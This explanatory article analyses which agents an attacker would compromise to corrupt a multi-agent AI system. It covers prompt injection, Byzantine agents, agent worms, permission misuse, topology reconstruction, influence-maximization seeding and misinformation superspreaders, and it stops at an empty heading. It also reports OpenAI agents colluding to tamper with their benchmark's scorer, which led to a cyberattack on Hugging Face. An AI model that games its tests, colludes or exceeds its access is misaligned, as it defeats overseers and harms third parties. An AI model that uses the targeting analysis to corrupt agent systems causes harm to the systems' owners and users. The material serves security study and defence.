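# Which agents an attacker should compromise to corrupt a multi-agent AI system

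## What is a compromised agent, and why might its position matter?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or files while they work on a task or share an environment. Each agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that acts on instructions and usually has a memory and tools such as a web browser. Splitting work among agents lets them specialise and work at the same time, but it also means that every agent acts on text that other agents wrote. A compromised agent is one whose behaviour serves an attacker instead of the system's owner. Its messages can mislead agents that the attacker did not tamper with.

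Many of these systems have fewer than ten agents, but some are much larger. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. It also cites Moltbook, a social platform only for agents, where hundreds of thousands of them form steeply hierarchical communities. Whatever the system's size, its agents seldom have equal standing. Some exchange messages with every other agent and some with only one, and some can run programs while others can only comment. The amount of damage may therefore depend on which agent the attacker compromises.

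### A team of four

Suppose a company runs a team of four agents that writes small programs. An orchestrator receives the user's request, assigns work to the others and combines their results. A web reader looks things up online. A coder writes programs and runs them. A reviewer checks the work. When a user asks for a script that converts a supplier's price list into the company's own format, the orchestrator sends the web reader to find the supplier's documentation, passes the web reader's summary to the coder, and passes the code to the reviewer. Once the reviewer approves the script, the orchestrator delivers it to the user.

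The team resembles Magentic-One, a system that Microsoft researchers released in 2024. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an Orchestrator that directs a WebSurfer, a FileSurfer (which reads local files), a Coder and a ComputerTerminal. The Orchestrator keeps one ledger of facts, guesses and plans and another of progress. At every step it decides whether the task is finished, whether the team is going in circles, which agent should act next and what to tell that agent to do. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model and runs whatever code it receives, so nothing at that point checks whether the code should be run. The reviewer in the team of four is not part of Microsoft's design.

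### The team as a graph

Researchers usually draw such a team as a directed graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow, or edge, for each channel between two agents. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) write the graph as $G=(V,E)$ in *Topology Matters*, where $V$ is the set of agents and an edge from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ sees $u$'s output. The pattern of edges is the system's topology. In the team of four, the only edges run both ways between the orchestrator and each of the other three agents, so the coder and the reviewer communicate only through the orchestrator.

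An agent's degree is the number of its direct connections, with a two-way link counted once. The orchestrator has degree 3, and each of the other agents has degree 1. An agent with far more connections than most is called a hub, and an agent with only one is called a leaf.

Betweenness measures something else, namely how often an agent sits on the shortest route between two others:

$$b(v)=\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

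Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between agents $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The sum runs over every pair of other agents. In the team of four, the orchestrator has three such pairs (web reader and coder, web reader and reviewer, coder and reviewer). All routes between them pass through the orchestrator, so its betweenness is 3. Each leaf has a betweenness of 0.

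The hub ranks first on both measures in this small star, but the two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose two teams of four, in which everyone can message everyone else on their team, are joined only through a ninth agent that has one contact in each team. The ninth agent has degree 2, the lowest of the nine. Its betweenness is 16, the highest, because every path between the 16 pairs of agents on different teams runs through it. An attacker would therefore start with the ninth agent to alter messages between the teams, but would choose a different agent to reach many others directly.

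Four topologies recur in the research. The table works them out for the example team, with every link two-way.

| Topology | Arrangement | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The orchestrator links to each of the other three | Orchestrator 3, others 1 | Orchestrator 3, others 0 |
| Chain | Web reader, coder, reviewer, orchestrator, in a line | Coder and reviewer 2, ends 1 | Coder and reviewer 2, ends 0 |
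| Tree | The star, plus a tester that links only to the coder | Orchestrator 3, coder 2, others 1 | Orchestrator 5, coder 3, others 0 |
| Complete | Every agent links to every other | 3 each | 0 each |

In the complete graph, all four agents have the same centrality scores, so if compromising one does more harm than compromising another, the cause must be its job or its permissions. The direction in which messages travel also matters. If the chain runs only from the web reader to the orchestrator, false text from the web reader can pass through the other three agents, while the orchestrator can mislead only the user, even though both agents have degree 1.

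Working software uses all of these shapes. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) gives the default topologies of three frameworks for building agent teams: a chain for MetaGPT, a tree for AutoGen and a star for CAMEL. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, subagents mainly report back to the main agent, which makes a star, while members of an "agent team" message one another directly and share a task list, which is close to a complete graph, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Agent teams are experimental and off by default, but once a user turns them on, Claude may form one without being asked, so the topology can change mid-session.

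Shared memory adds connections that are easy to overlook. Fourney and colleagues give the Orchestrator control of the ledgers, but *SentinelAgent* (2025), a study of anomaly detection, draws the same system with the ledger as a memory node open to every agent. If a leaf can write to that node and the other agents read from it, the leaf has a route to all of them that isn't reflected in its degree of 1. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, lists memory sharing with network structure and routing rules among the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

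### How an agent goes wrong

The web reader opens a page where someone has planted text addressed to AI systems, and it obeys that text as if the agent's owner had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to "instruction boundary collapse". An agent's software joins the owner's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Every agent that reads outside material has this weakness to some degree.

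Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, identifies three ways that having several agents adds to the problem: messages between agents carry injected text past defences that monitor only the system's outer boundary, shared tools let one agent use another's privileges, and a compromised worker can influence the orchestrator above it. In Nandy's tests on a six-agent system, text planted in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts.

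An attacker may also control the agent itself. Every agent has a system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role, and anyone who can edit it can corrupt the agent without planting anything for it to read. Computer scientists call a component that misbehaves in arbitrary ways "Byzantine". The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019, a reprint of a 1982 paper), in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them tell different colleagues different things. With spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so one traitor can keep two loyal generals from agreeing. With written messages that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. Both results concern the number of traitors and not their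 positions, since any general can send a messenger to any other.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "Byzantine agent" to language models. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, with 300 attacks on four-agent teams in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Some attacks alter the user's request, some plant text in the team's environment, and some corrupt agents directly. To create a Byzantine agent, the researchers added malicious instructions to one agent's system prompt and left the other agents unchanged. The corrupted agent then gave wrong facts, sabotaged its tools or filled the conversation with noise.

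Kavathekar and colleagues ran the attacks on ten models. In Magentic-One, a single Byzantine agent achieved the attacker's aim in about 44% of cases on average, compared with 27% for text planted in the environment and 82% for a malicious instruction in the user's own request. A Byzantine agent succeeded in about 47% of cases in two less centralised set-ups, one in which agents take turns in a fixed order and one in which they hand over to each other as they see fit. Teams with colluding agents scored far lower, about 4% in Magentic-One, partly because often one colluder completed the malicious task and the other failed, and these cases did not count as successes. The low score therefore does not show that two compromised agents are safer than one.

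These figures come from older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in most of the attacks the researchers had given the agents access to the tool the attacker needed. The figures also don't show whether a compromised agent's position matters, because the main results compare attacks, models and set-ups without separating cases by which of the four agents was the Byzantine one. Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure, which is a sensible reading of the design, but they did not test this by corrupting an orchestrator and a worker in turn.

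Agents also make honest mistakes. For example, the web reader misreads a table, the coder uses the wrong figure, and the reviewer confirms that the code matches the figure it was given. Xu and colleagues describe how such errors compound as each flawed result feeds into the next step. They also cite studies of debate among agents in which some agents start with the right answer, then switch after reading their peers' persuasive but faulty reasoning.

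Other agents may find it hard to tell a compromised agent from one that has made an honest mistake. The compromised agent's position matters because an attacker can choose it. The risk therefore depends on the most damage an attacker could do through any agent within reach, whereas average damage is a fair guide to the risk from honest mistakes, which aren't aimed at a particular agent. The agents within reach depend on the method of attack. Injected text enters through agents that read outside material, while a malicious operator who controls the system prompts could corrupt any agent in the system.

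Some failures fit none of these descriptions. The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier worked together to tamper with the program that scored their benchmark, which resulted in a successful cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Passaro and colleagues mention no outsider steering the agents.

### Four kinds of harm

"Damage" covers several different outcomes, and researchers measure them in different ways.

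The simplest form of corruption is a wrong group answer, which experimenters measure by counting how often the team returns one. In the team of four, a lie from the web reader has to get past the orchestrator, and perhaps the coder and the reviewer, before it affects the script. A lie from the orchestrator reaches the result more easily because the orchestrator writes the final answer. The reviewer has only one connection, but if it approves bad work, there may be no later check.

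A convention can change without anyone making a false statement. A convention is a shared practice that works because everyone follows it, like a file format or a word for something. Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 agents that had already settled on one of two words, then added a committed minority of agents that always use the other word. They looked for the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. On their most unequal network, the median was 3% of the population when the committed agents were those with the most connections, 16% when they were chosen at random and 35% when they were those with the fewest connections. For this kind of harm, in this model, an attacker who compromises the least connected agents needs more than ten times as many as one who compromises the most connected.

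An agent worm is a prompt or idea that spreads by making each agent that adopts it pass it on to other agents. Xu and colleagues review several demonstrations, in which the malicious text travels through ordinary messages or is stored in agents' memories. Researchers usually measure how many agents the worm reaches and how quickly. In a star network, a worm that starts at the hub can reach every other agent in one step. A worm that starts at a leaf needs two steps, and the first must succeed against the hub. In a large network, the number of onward routes the first victims have may matter more.

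The last kind is misuse of one agent's permissions, which may not require any spread to other agents. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone else induces to misuse its legitimate authority. An attacker who controls the coder can immediately run programs on the company's computers without influencing the orchestrator, even though the coder's betweenness is 0.

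An attacker sometimes wants access that belongs to an agent other than the compromised one. Liu and colleagues gave one agent in a team of four, five or six an invented document full of personal details, and told another to extract those details in up to ten rounds of conversation. They varied the network's topology and both agents' positions in it. More of the private data leaked when the network was denser, when the two agents were closer together and when the agent with the document was more central. Complete networks were among those that leaked most, while chains and trees leaked least. This attacker therefore needs a position near a particular target, which can't be found from a general ranking of the agents.

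So an attacker who can corrupt only one agent might choose the orchestrator to falsify the answer, or the coder to gain control of a machine. Experiments may not confirm these guesses, because a language model can reject what it reads, and although more agents read a hub's messages, they may also check them more closely.

### Choosing a limited number of agents

All of this fits one general problem, which is to find the set $S$ of at most $k$ agents that maximizes $H(S)$, the expected harm when the attacker controls $S$.

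$$\max_{S\subseteq V,\;|S|=k} H(S)$$

A tester who can compromise only one of four agents can try each in turn, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten agents from 100. Ranking agents individually may not find the best set, because the two strongest may influence the same other agents. Influence maximization, a branch of network mathematics, studies how to choose such sets. The function $H$ also changes with the kind of harm, so the best set for spreading a worm may be a poor one for stealing a document. And an attacker can choose only from the agents within reach, which may exclude the most valuable ones.

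Defenders also need to know where a compromise would do the most harm, because they cannot assign a human supervisor to every agent or check every message twice. Passaro and colleagues argue that assessing a multi-agent system's safety requires mapping which agents interact. For most of the models they tested, populations on a network were easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other, so a safety test that ignores topology can make a system look more robust than it is.

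Keeping a system's topology secret offers limited protection. *Illusion* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise the topology, assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the agents or their connections but has obtained the messages that pass between them. The attacker tries to reconstruct the topology from the order and content of those messages. If that succeeds, the attacker can target the critical agents.

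## How does influence maximization choose where to start?

Influence maximization began in marketing, as the problem of choosing a seed set (the nodes from which something starts to spread) that reaches as many other nodes as possible. A company that has the budget to win over only a few customers wants those who will influence the most other people, just as an attacker who can compromise only a few agents wants those that will corrupt the most others.

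Domingos and Richardson (2001), in *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, objected that direct marketers valued each customer only by what that customer would buy. They added the customer's network value, which is the expected profit from other people the customer influences, directly or through others. They estimated it from 2.8 million ratings on a film recommendation website, where one user's ratings affected what the site recommended to others. For the film *Space Jam*, a few of the 9,585 active users had very high network values. A value of 20 meant that marketing to one person was equivalent to marketing to 20 more for free.

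Two customers may influence the same people, so Domingos and Richardson compared scoring each customer separately with methods that accounted for the customers already chosen. Separate scoring was fast, but it earned much less when the company gave away or discounted tickets. A year later, in *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, Richardson and Domingos greatly reduced the computation needed by using a model in which influences add up, so the best customers can be found by solving a set of linear equations.

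*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) turned this into the problem that researchers study today. The problem is to find the set $S$ of $k$ seed nodes that maximizes $\sigma(S)$, the expected number of nodes reached from $S$. $\sigma(S)$ is the earlier harm function $H(S)$ when harm means the number of agents reached. The results below still hold if agents are weighted by importance.

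### Two models of spread

Calculating $\sigma(S)$ requires a rule for how nodes affect each other. Kempe and colleagues analysed two such rules. In both, a node is either active (it has adopted the idea) or inactive, and an active node stays active.

The independent cascade model treats every contact as a separate gamble:

1. The seeds start out active.
2. When a node $v$ becomes active, it gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour $w$. It succeeds with probability $p_{v,w}$, whatever has happened so far.
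3. If it succeeds, $w$ is active from the next round and gets its own chances. If it fails, $v$ never tries $w$ again.
4. The process stops when a round produces no newly active nodes.

Suppose every attempt succeeds half the time in the earlier team of four, a star with the orchestrator at the centre. Starting from the orchestrator, the expected number of active agents is $1+3(0.5)=2.5$. Starting from the coder, it is $1+0.5+2(0.25)=2$, because the idea has to pass through the orchestrator to reach the other two. If every attempt succeeds, both starting points reach all four agents. The hub's advantage under this model is modest in a team this small.

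In the linear threshold model, pressure from different neighbours adds up. Each neighbour $w$ of a node $v$ has a weight $b_{v,w}$, and the weights on $v$ total at most 1. Before the process starts, $v$ draws a threshold $\theta_v$ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It becomes active in the first round in which its active neighbours carry enough weight:

$$\sum_{w\ \text{active}} b_{v,w}\ \ge\ \theta_v$$

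If the orchestrator gives each of its three workers a weight of one third, one active worker has a one-in-three chance of converting it, two have a two-in-three chance, and three are certain to convert it. Each node's threshold is drawn at random because how easily the node can be converted is unknown. Once the thresholds are set, the rest of the process is deterministic.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy method

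A small example shows why ranking nodes one by one can go wrong. Transmission always succeeds, and the three candidate seeds, A, B and C, do not reach one another. A reaches five other nodes. B reaches four, three of which A also reaches. C reaches three that neither A nor B reaches. The totals below include the seeds.

| Seeds | Nodes reached |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 8 |
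| B and C | 9 |
| A and C | 10 |

A and C make the best pair of seeds, even though A and B have the highest degrees. B adds five nodes on its own but only two after A is chosen (itself and the one node A doesn't reach). C adds four whether or not A is chosen.

Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns submodularity. A function $f$ is submodular if a new element $v$ never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For all $S\subseteq T$ and every $v$ outside $T$,

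$$f(S\cup\{v\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{v\})-f(T)$$

Kempe and colleagues proved that $\sigma$ is submodular in both models. In the independent cascade, flipping the coin for every link before the process starts, instead of when a node makes its attempt, doesn't change the outcome. Links whose coins succeed are "live", and a node ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to it from a seed. With the coins fixed, each seed reaches a definite set of nodes, as A, B and C do, and a new seed adds only the nodes that earlier seeds miss. The number it adds never rises as the seed set grows, and averaging over all possible coin flips preserves this property. The proof for linear thresholds is similar, except that each node has at most one live incoming link, chosen with probability equal to that link's weight.

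Finding the best seed set exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof for the cascade model uses set cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether $k$ sets from a given collection together contain every element. Each set becomes a node that is certain to activate the elements it contains. Then $k$ seeds can reach every element only if $k$ sets can cover them all, so a fast way to find the best seeds would also solve set cover.

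The greedy method starts with the node that has the largest reach, then repeatedly adds the node that most increases the reach of the set, until it has $k$ nodes. In the table, it picks A and then C. To choose ten agents from 100, it makes 955 comparisons instead of examining 17 trillion sets.

Submodularity limits how badly this can turn out. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the reach of the best $k$ seeds, and suppose the greedy method has chosen some seeds and is still short of $\mathrm{OPT}$ by some gap. Adding all $k$ of the best seeds to its set would close the gap. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately total at least as much, so at least one of them would close $1/k$ of the gap by itself. The greedy method takes a node at least that good. Each choice therefore leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the previous gap, and after $k$ choices

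$$\sigma(S_{\text{greedy}})\ \ge\ \left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right]\mathrm{OPT}\ >\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\mathrm{OPT}\ \approx\ 0.63\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

This argument goes back to a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher about submodular functions in general. In practice the guarantee is slightly weaker, because nobody had an efficient way to compute $\sigma$ exactly, so Kempe and colleagues estimated it by simulating the process 10,000 times for each set.

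The greedy method can still miss the best set. Suppose D reaches four nodes. E reaches two of them, F reaches the other two, and E and F each reach one more node that no other starting node reaches. Counting the starting node itself, D scores 5 and E and F score 4 each. The greedy method picks D first and reaches a total of 7 after adding E or F, while E and F together reach 8.

Kempe and colleagues tested the method on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by co-authorship. Under the linear threshold model, greedy seeds reached about 18% more people than the same number of highest-degree seeds, and over 40% more than the seeds with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The network was too large to compute the optimum, so they could not tell how close the greedy seeds came to it.

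### Why hubs can be poor seeds

Much of the gap arose because many of the best-connected physicists were linked to one another, so targeting all of them was wasteful. The effect was strongest in an independent cascade where each link had a 10% chance of transmission. A single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network, including most of the other hubs, so further high-degree seeds added almost nothing. Beyond 12 seeds, even random choices did better than the highest-degree nodes, because some of them were in parts of the network that the first hub hadn't reached.

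A hub can also have many connections in an unimportant part of the network. In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010) measured a node's position by peeling the network in layers. They first removed every node with one connection, repeating until no such nodes were left, and grouped the removed nodes as the first shell. They then did the same for nodes with two connections, then three, and so on. The nodes removed last make up the core.

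Kitsak and colleagues simulated outbreaks on four real networks, including one of 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal and one of patients who had shared hospital wards in Sweden. Outbreaks that began in the same shell reached similar numbers of people whatever the starting node's degree, and outbreaks from many hubs on the periphery spread poorly. Betweenness predicted reach worse than shell or degree. When outbreaks on the hospital network started from several nodes at once, the highest-degree nodes reached more people than the innermost ones, because the innermost nodes are close together and infect the same people. Choosing high-ranking nodes with no direct links to each other worked best.

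These simulations used low transmission probabilities. When transmission is likely, an outbreak covers most of the network wherever it starts, so the choice of seed hardly matters. The shell measure is also of little use for small agent teams, because it gives every agent the same rank in each of the four topologies described earlier. Peeling removes all of a star, chain or tree in the first layer, and every node in a complete graph belongs to the same layer.

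Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal would break a network into small pieces. They scored each node $i$ by its collective influence:

$$\mathrm{CI}_\ell(i)=(k_i-1)\sum_{j\in\partial \mathrm{Ball}(i,\ell)}(k_j-1)$$

Here $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and the sum covers the nodes exactly $\ell$ steps away from it. A node with few connections can score highly if there are hubs $\ell$ steps away. The algorithm removes the top-scoring node, recalculates the scores and repeats. It broke apart a network of Twitter users. Removing the same number of nodes by degree or other standard rankings still left a connected group of roughly 30–70% of users. The mathematics strictly applies only to random networks with few short loops.

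Suppose node X links to three hubs, each of which also links to ten leaves. With $\ell=1$, X scores $2\times(10+10+10)=60$ and each hub scores $10\times 2=20$, although X has degree 3 and the hubs have degree 11. Removing X splits the network into three stars of 11 nodes each, while removing a hub keeps 23 nodes connected.

But whether X or a hub is the better place to start a cascade depends on how easily nodes accept what they receive, which a map of the connections doesn't show. If every link transmits with probability $p$, a cascade from X reaches $3p+30p^2$ other nodes on average, and one from a hub reaches $11p+2p^2+20p^3$. At $p=0.1$, the hub reaches nearly twice as many (1.14 against 0.6). The two are equal at $p=0.4$, and at $p=0.5$ X is slightly ahead, with 9 against 8.5.

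### When one contact is not enough

In both of Kempe and colleagues' models, a single active neighbour can be enough to convert a node. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that many behaviours are complex contagions, which require contact with at least two different sources. Hearing from the same source twice doesn't count. For instance, doctors hesitated to adopt new treatments until they saw colleagues using them, and a strange story is more believable when several people tell it.

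When a node adopts only after several neighbours have, the positions of the seeds can determine whether adoption spreads. For example, 16 nodes might form a circle in which each is linked to the two nearest nodes on either side and adopts only after two neighbours have. A single seed converts no other node. Two adjacent seeds convert the next node in each direction, because it is linked to both, and adoption continues until it reaches all 16. Two seeds on opposite sides of the circle convert no other node, because no node is linked to both.

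Centola and Macy started their simulations of complex contagion by seeding a random node and all its neighbours, so that the contagion had enough support to start spreading. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compares such grouped seeds with seeds scattered at random. On clustered networks, scattering the seeds held back the spread when a single contact was unlikely to persuade anyone. On random networks, scattering them helped slightly, because more nodes had a seed among their neighbours.

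Complex contagion also breaks the greedy guarantee, which depends on diminishing returns. On the circle, the first seed adds one node, but a second seed beside it adds 15. If nodes need three active neighbours, the greedy method may have no basis for its second choice, because no second seed converts any other node. The guarantee holds in the linear threshold model only because the thresholds are random. Kempe and colleagues showed that when thresholds are fixed, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a small constant share of the best reach unless P = NP.

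Bridges between groups also lose much of their value. The ninth agent in the earlier example could pass a rumour between the two teams, but not a practice that needs two sources, because that agent has only one contact in each team. Centola and Macy calculated that, on a ring like the one above, a shortcut needs three links to carry a contagion that requires two sources, while a simple contagion needs one. This result depends on strict thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long-distance links speed up the spread when nodes sometimes adopt below their threshold.

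Hubs are harder to convert when a node adopts only after a certain share of its neighbours have. If that share is an eighth, a node with eight connections needs one adopting neighbour, and a node with 48 needs six. An attacker who controls a hub directly therefore gains a node that is difficult to convert from the edge of the network. But the hub still counts as only one adopter for each of its neighbours, and they need more than one.

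*The Influence “Paradox”* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) simulated adoption among 100 people who had seven connections on average and adopted once 15% of their contacts had. The seeds were the ten best-connected people. Everyone adopted when connections were random, but only just over half did when connections were concentrated on a few hubs. One explanation is that a hub's followers have few links to each other and so cannot reinforce one another. Because the simulation compared networks, not choices of seeds, it doesn't show that other seeds would have done better in the network with hubs. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reported a field trial in 200 Malawian villages that found signs of complex contagion, yet choosing central farmers as seeds still helped.

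### A few more seeds at random

Finding good seeds takes information, and using more seeds may be easier. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) showed that in the independent cascade model, across a broad range of random networks, either a randomly chosen set with a few more seeds can reach more nodes than the optimal set, or the optimal set itself doesn't reach many.

In a 2018 draft, Akbarpour and colleagues explain the idea with a star that has a very large number of leaves, $n$, and a 50% chance of transmission on each link. Starting at the centre reaches about $n/2$ nodes. A single random seed is almost certainly a leaf, which activates the centre half the time, so it reaches about $n/4$. With $x$ random seeds, the centre escapes only if all $x$ attempts fail, and the expected reach is about

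$$\frac{n}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{x}}\right)$$

Six random seeds achieve about 98% of what seeding the centre does. The same reasoning applies to networks with a few very large hubs. A hub's many connections make it a good seed, but they also make a random seed likely to be next to it.

The proof by Akbarpour and colleagues favors the optimal strategy by letting the planner know in advance which transmissions will succeed. Random seeding still matched it with a number of extra seeds that is tiny compared with the size of the network. In the draft's simulations, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones on networks from Indian villages. Among Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones, even when the information had only two rounds to spread.

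Several conditions limit how far this applies to AI agents. The network must be dense enough, or transmission likely enough, for the information to spread widely. The attacker must also be able to add seeds easily anywhere in the network, but may have only a few agents within reach. A few extra seeds are a small share of a large network, but in a team of four, adding a second seed means compromising half the team. If the attacker needs to reach many agents quickly, random seeding may require more than a handful of extra seeds, although the draft proves that the multiple needed grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size.

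Random seeding does poorly when a node needs several active neighbours before it activates, as Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) reports that, in simulations of this kind of spread, seeds chosen using the network's structure achieved about 80% of the best possible reach, compared with about 50% for random seeds. Hiding the structure of a large system may therefore offer little protection against a worm that needs only one contact to spread, but somewhat more against an attempt to change a convention, where an agent may need to see several neighbours switch first.

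### What the theory assumes

The greedy method needs a map of every link and an estimate of its strength. Mapping a network of people is expensive. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages takes eight months and about $190,000. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) studies how many questions about the network a planner must ask to choose seeds well, and finds that the information is worth less as the number of seeds grows. The owner of an agent system can often read the connections from its configuration, except for the shared-memory routes and mid-session changes described earlier.

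Transmission chances are also fixed in advance. In the basic cascade model, $p_{v,w}$ is the same whether the message is plausible or absurd, and whether or not $w$ has already rejected it from three other agents. Kempe and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by letting the chance depend on earlier failed attempts. If each failure makes a node harder to persuade, returns still diminish and the 63% guarantee holds, but it may not hold if failures make the node easier to persuade.

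The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for language models. The cascade model treats success on each link as independent, but many agents in a system may be copies of one model with similar instructions, and a message that fools one copy will probably fool the others. In the large star with six random seeds, at least one seed corrupts the centre 98% of the time if their attempts are independent. If the centre responds identically to all six, the chance is 50%, the same as with one seed. When responses are correlated, extra seeds add much less than the theory predicts, and a message tends to spread almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

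In the basic models, an active node never recovers. Real agents can, for instance when an operator clears their memory or a session ends. Kempe and colleagues handled one version of recovery, in which every node draws a new threshold at each step. They made a copy of the network for each step and linked each node to its neighbours' copies from the step before. The greedy guarantee carries over to this larger network, but the attacker must now choose when to activate nodes as well as which ones, and the best plan may not use all its seeds at the start.

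## Do the best-connected people spread misinformation furthest?

The models in the previous section assume a chance of transmission for each link, while studies of misinformation among people track how real messages spread. Most of these studies use data from Twitter (now X), where people see posts from accounts they follow and can retweet them to their own followers. Across the studies, a tiny share of accounts spreads most of the false news, but there is weaker evidence that these accounts succeed because they have the most connections.

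### A few accounts do most of the sharing

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and collected their posts from August to early December 2016. They counted a link as fake news if it led to one of 300 websites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial checks. About 16 people, or 0.1% of the sample, shared almost 80% of these links. The median member of this group of "supersharers" tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the median person in the sample. The researchers thought many supersharers were partly automated.

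Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied a much larger panel during the 2020 election. They defined supersharers as the most prolific people who together shared 80% of the fake news, and found that few people made up this group. They saw little sign of automation. At most about 7% of the supersharers were bots, and three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets, apparently made by hand.

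Both studies count what people sent, but DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, counted how often others retweeted it. They searched a 10% sample of all public tweets for links to any of 738 unreliable sources. They ranked 47,012 accounts by their behaviour in January and February 2020, then calculated what share of the retweets over the next eight months went to posts by the top-ranked accounts.

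| Study | Accounts | Share of the false or unreliable content |
|---|---|---|
| Grinberg and colleagues | 0.1% of 16,442 voters | 79.8% of links shared |
| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues | 0.3% of 664,391 voters | 80% of links shared |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 10 accounts (0.003%) | Over 34% of retweets |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 1,000 accounts (0.25%) | 73–78% of retweets |

These figures don't show how much misinformation would disappear if the accounts were removed. The calculation for retweets assumes that nobody else would have posted the same links. In the 2020 voter panel, supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. But they were the only source of it for 11% of their followers, and the rest would still have received some without them.

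### Active, central or persuasive

An account can get many retweets by posting often, having a large audience, or posting things its audience wants to pass on. If it makes $m$ posts, each reaching $d$ followers who each retweet with probability $q$, it can expect $m \times d \times q$ retweets from its followers. In this invented example, three accounts each have ten times the ordinary account's value on one factor.

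| Account | Posts | Followers | Chance that a follower retweets | Retweets | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Active | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1 |
| Central | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| Persuasive | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 10 |

The last column shows the h-index, a measure of scholars' influence applied here to retweets. An account has an h-index of at least 10 if ten or more of its posts each earned at least ten retweets. Posting often does little by itself to raise the score, but the score doesn't show whether the retweets came from a large audience or a persuasive message.

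DeVerna and colleagues compared four rankings of accounts, by h-index, total retweets, number of followers and likelihood of being a bot. The top ten accounts by h-index or total retweets received over 34% of later retweets, close to the 38% for ten accounts chosen with perfect foresight. The ten accounts with the most followers received almost none, and the bot ranking did even worse. An account needed to post only one unreliable link to be ranked, so a very popular account that rarely posted such links could still top the list by followers.

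Being well connected still helped accounts spread misinformation. The superspreaders the study identified tended to be responsible for more of the unreliable content if they had more followers (a correlation of 0.42). In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, verified accounts made up less than 6% of the accounts posting low-credibility vaccine content but received about 34% of the retweets of that content.

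Baribi-Bartov and colleagues measured activity and network position separately. They scored position by adding up the number of connections held by everyone a person was connected to. The median supersharer ranked in the 86th percentile of the panel on that score, and 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer. Supersharers also drew more replies, retweets and quotes than other groups, relative to their number of followers. They were therefore active, central and engaging, but it is hard to tell from an observational study which came first, because frequent posting may attract followers and having followers may encourage people to post.

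None of these studies observed whether anyone believed the posts. People share things for reasons other than belief, such as amusement or showing which side they are on. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) analysed three surveys in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* and found correlations of only 0.34 to 0.61 between people's belief in false claims and their willingness to share them.

More recent work supports the ranking by h-index. In *Unmasking Superspreaders*, Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026) tested 27 measures on conspiracy tweets and found an adapted h-index effective for identifying human superspreaders. Some of the other measures used likes, replies and the followers of whoever retweeted a post. The tweets they studied also date from 2020, so the result does not show whether the pattern has survived the changes at X since then.

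### Who gets credit for a retweet?

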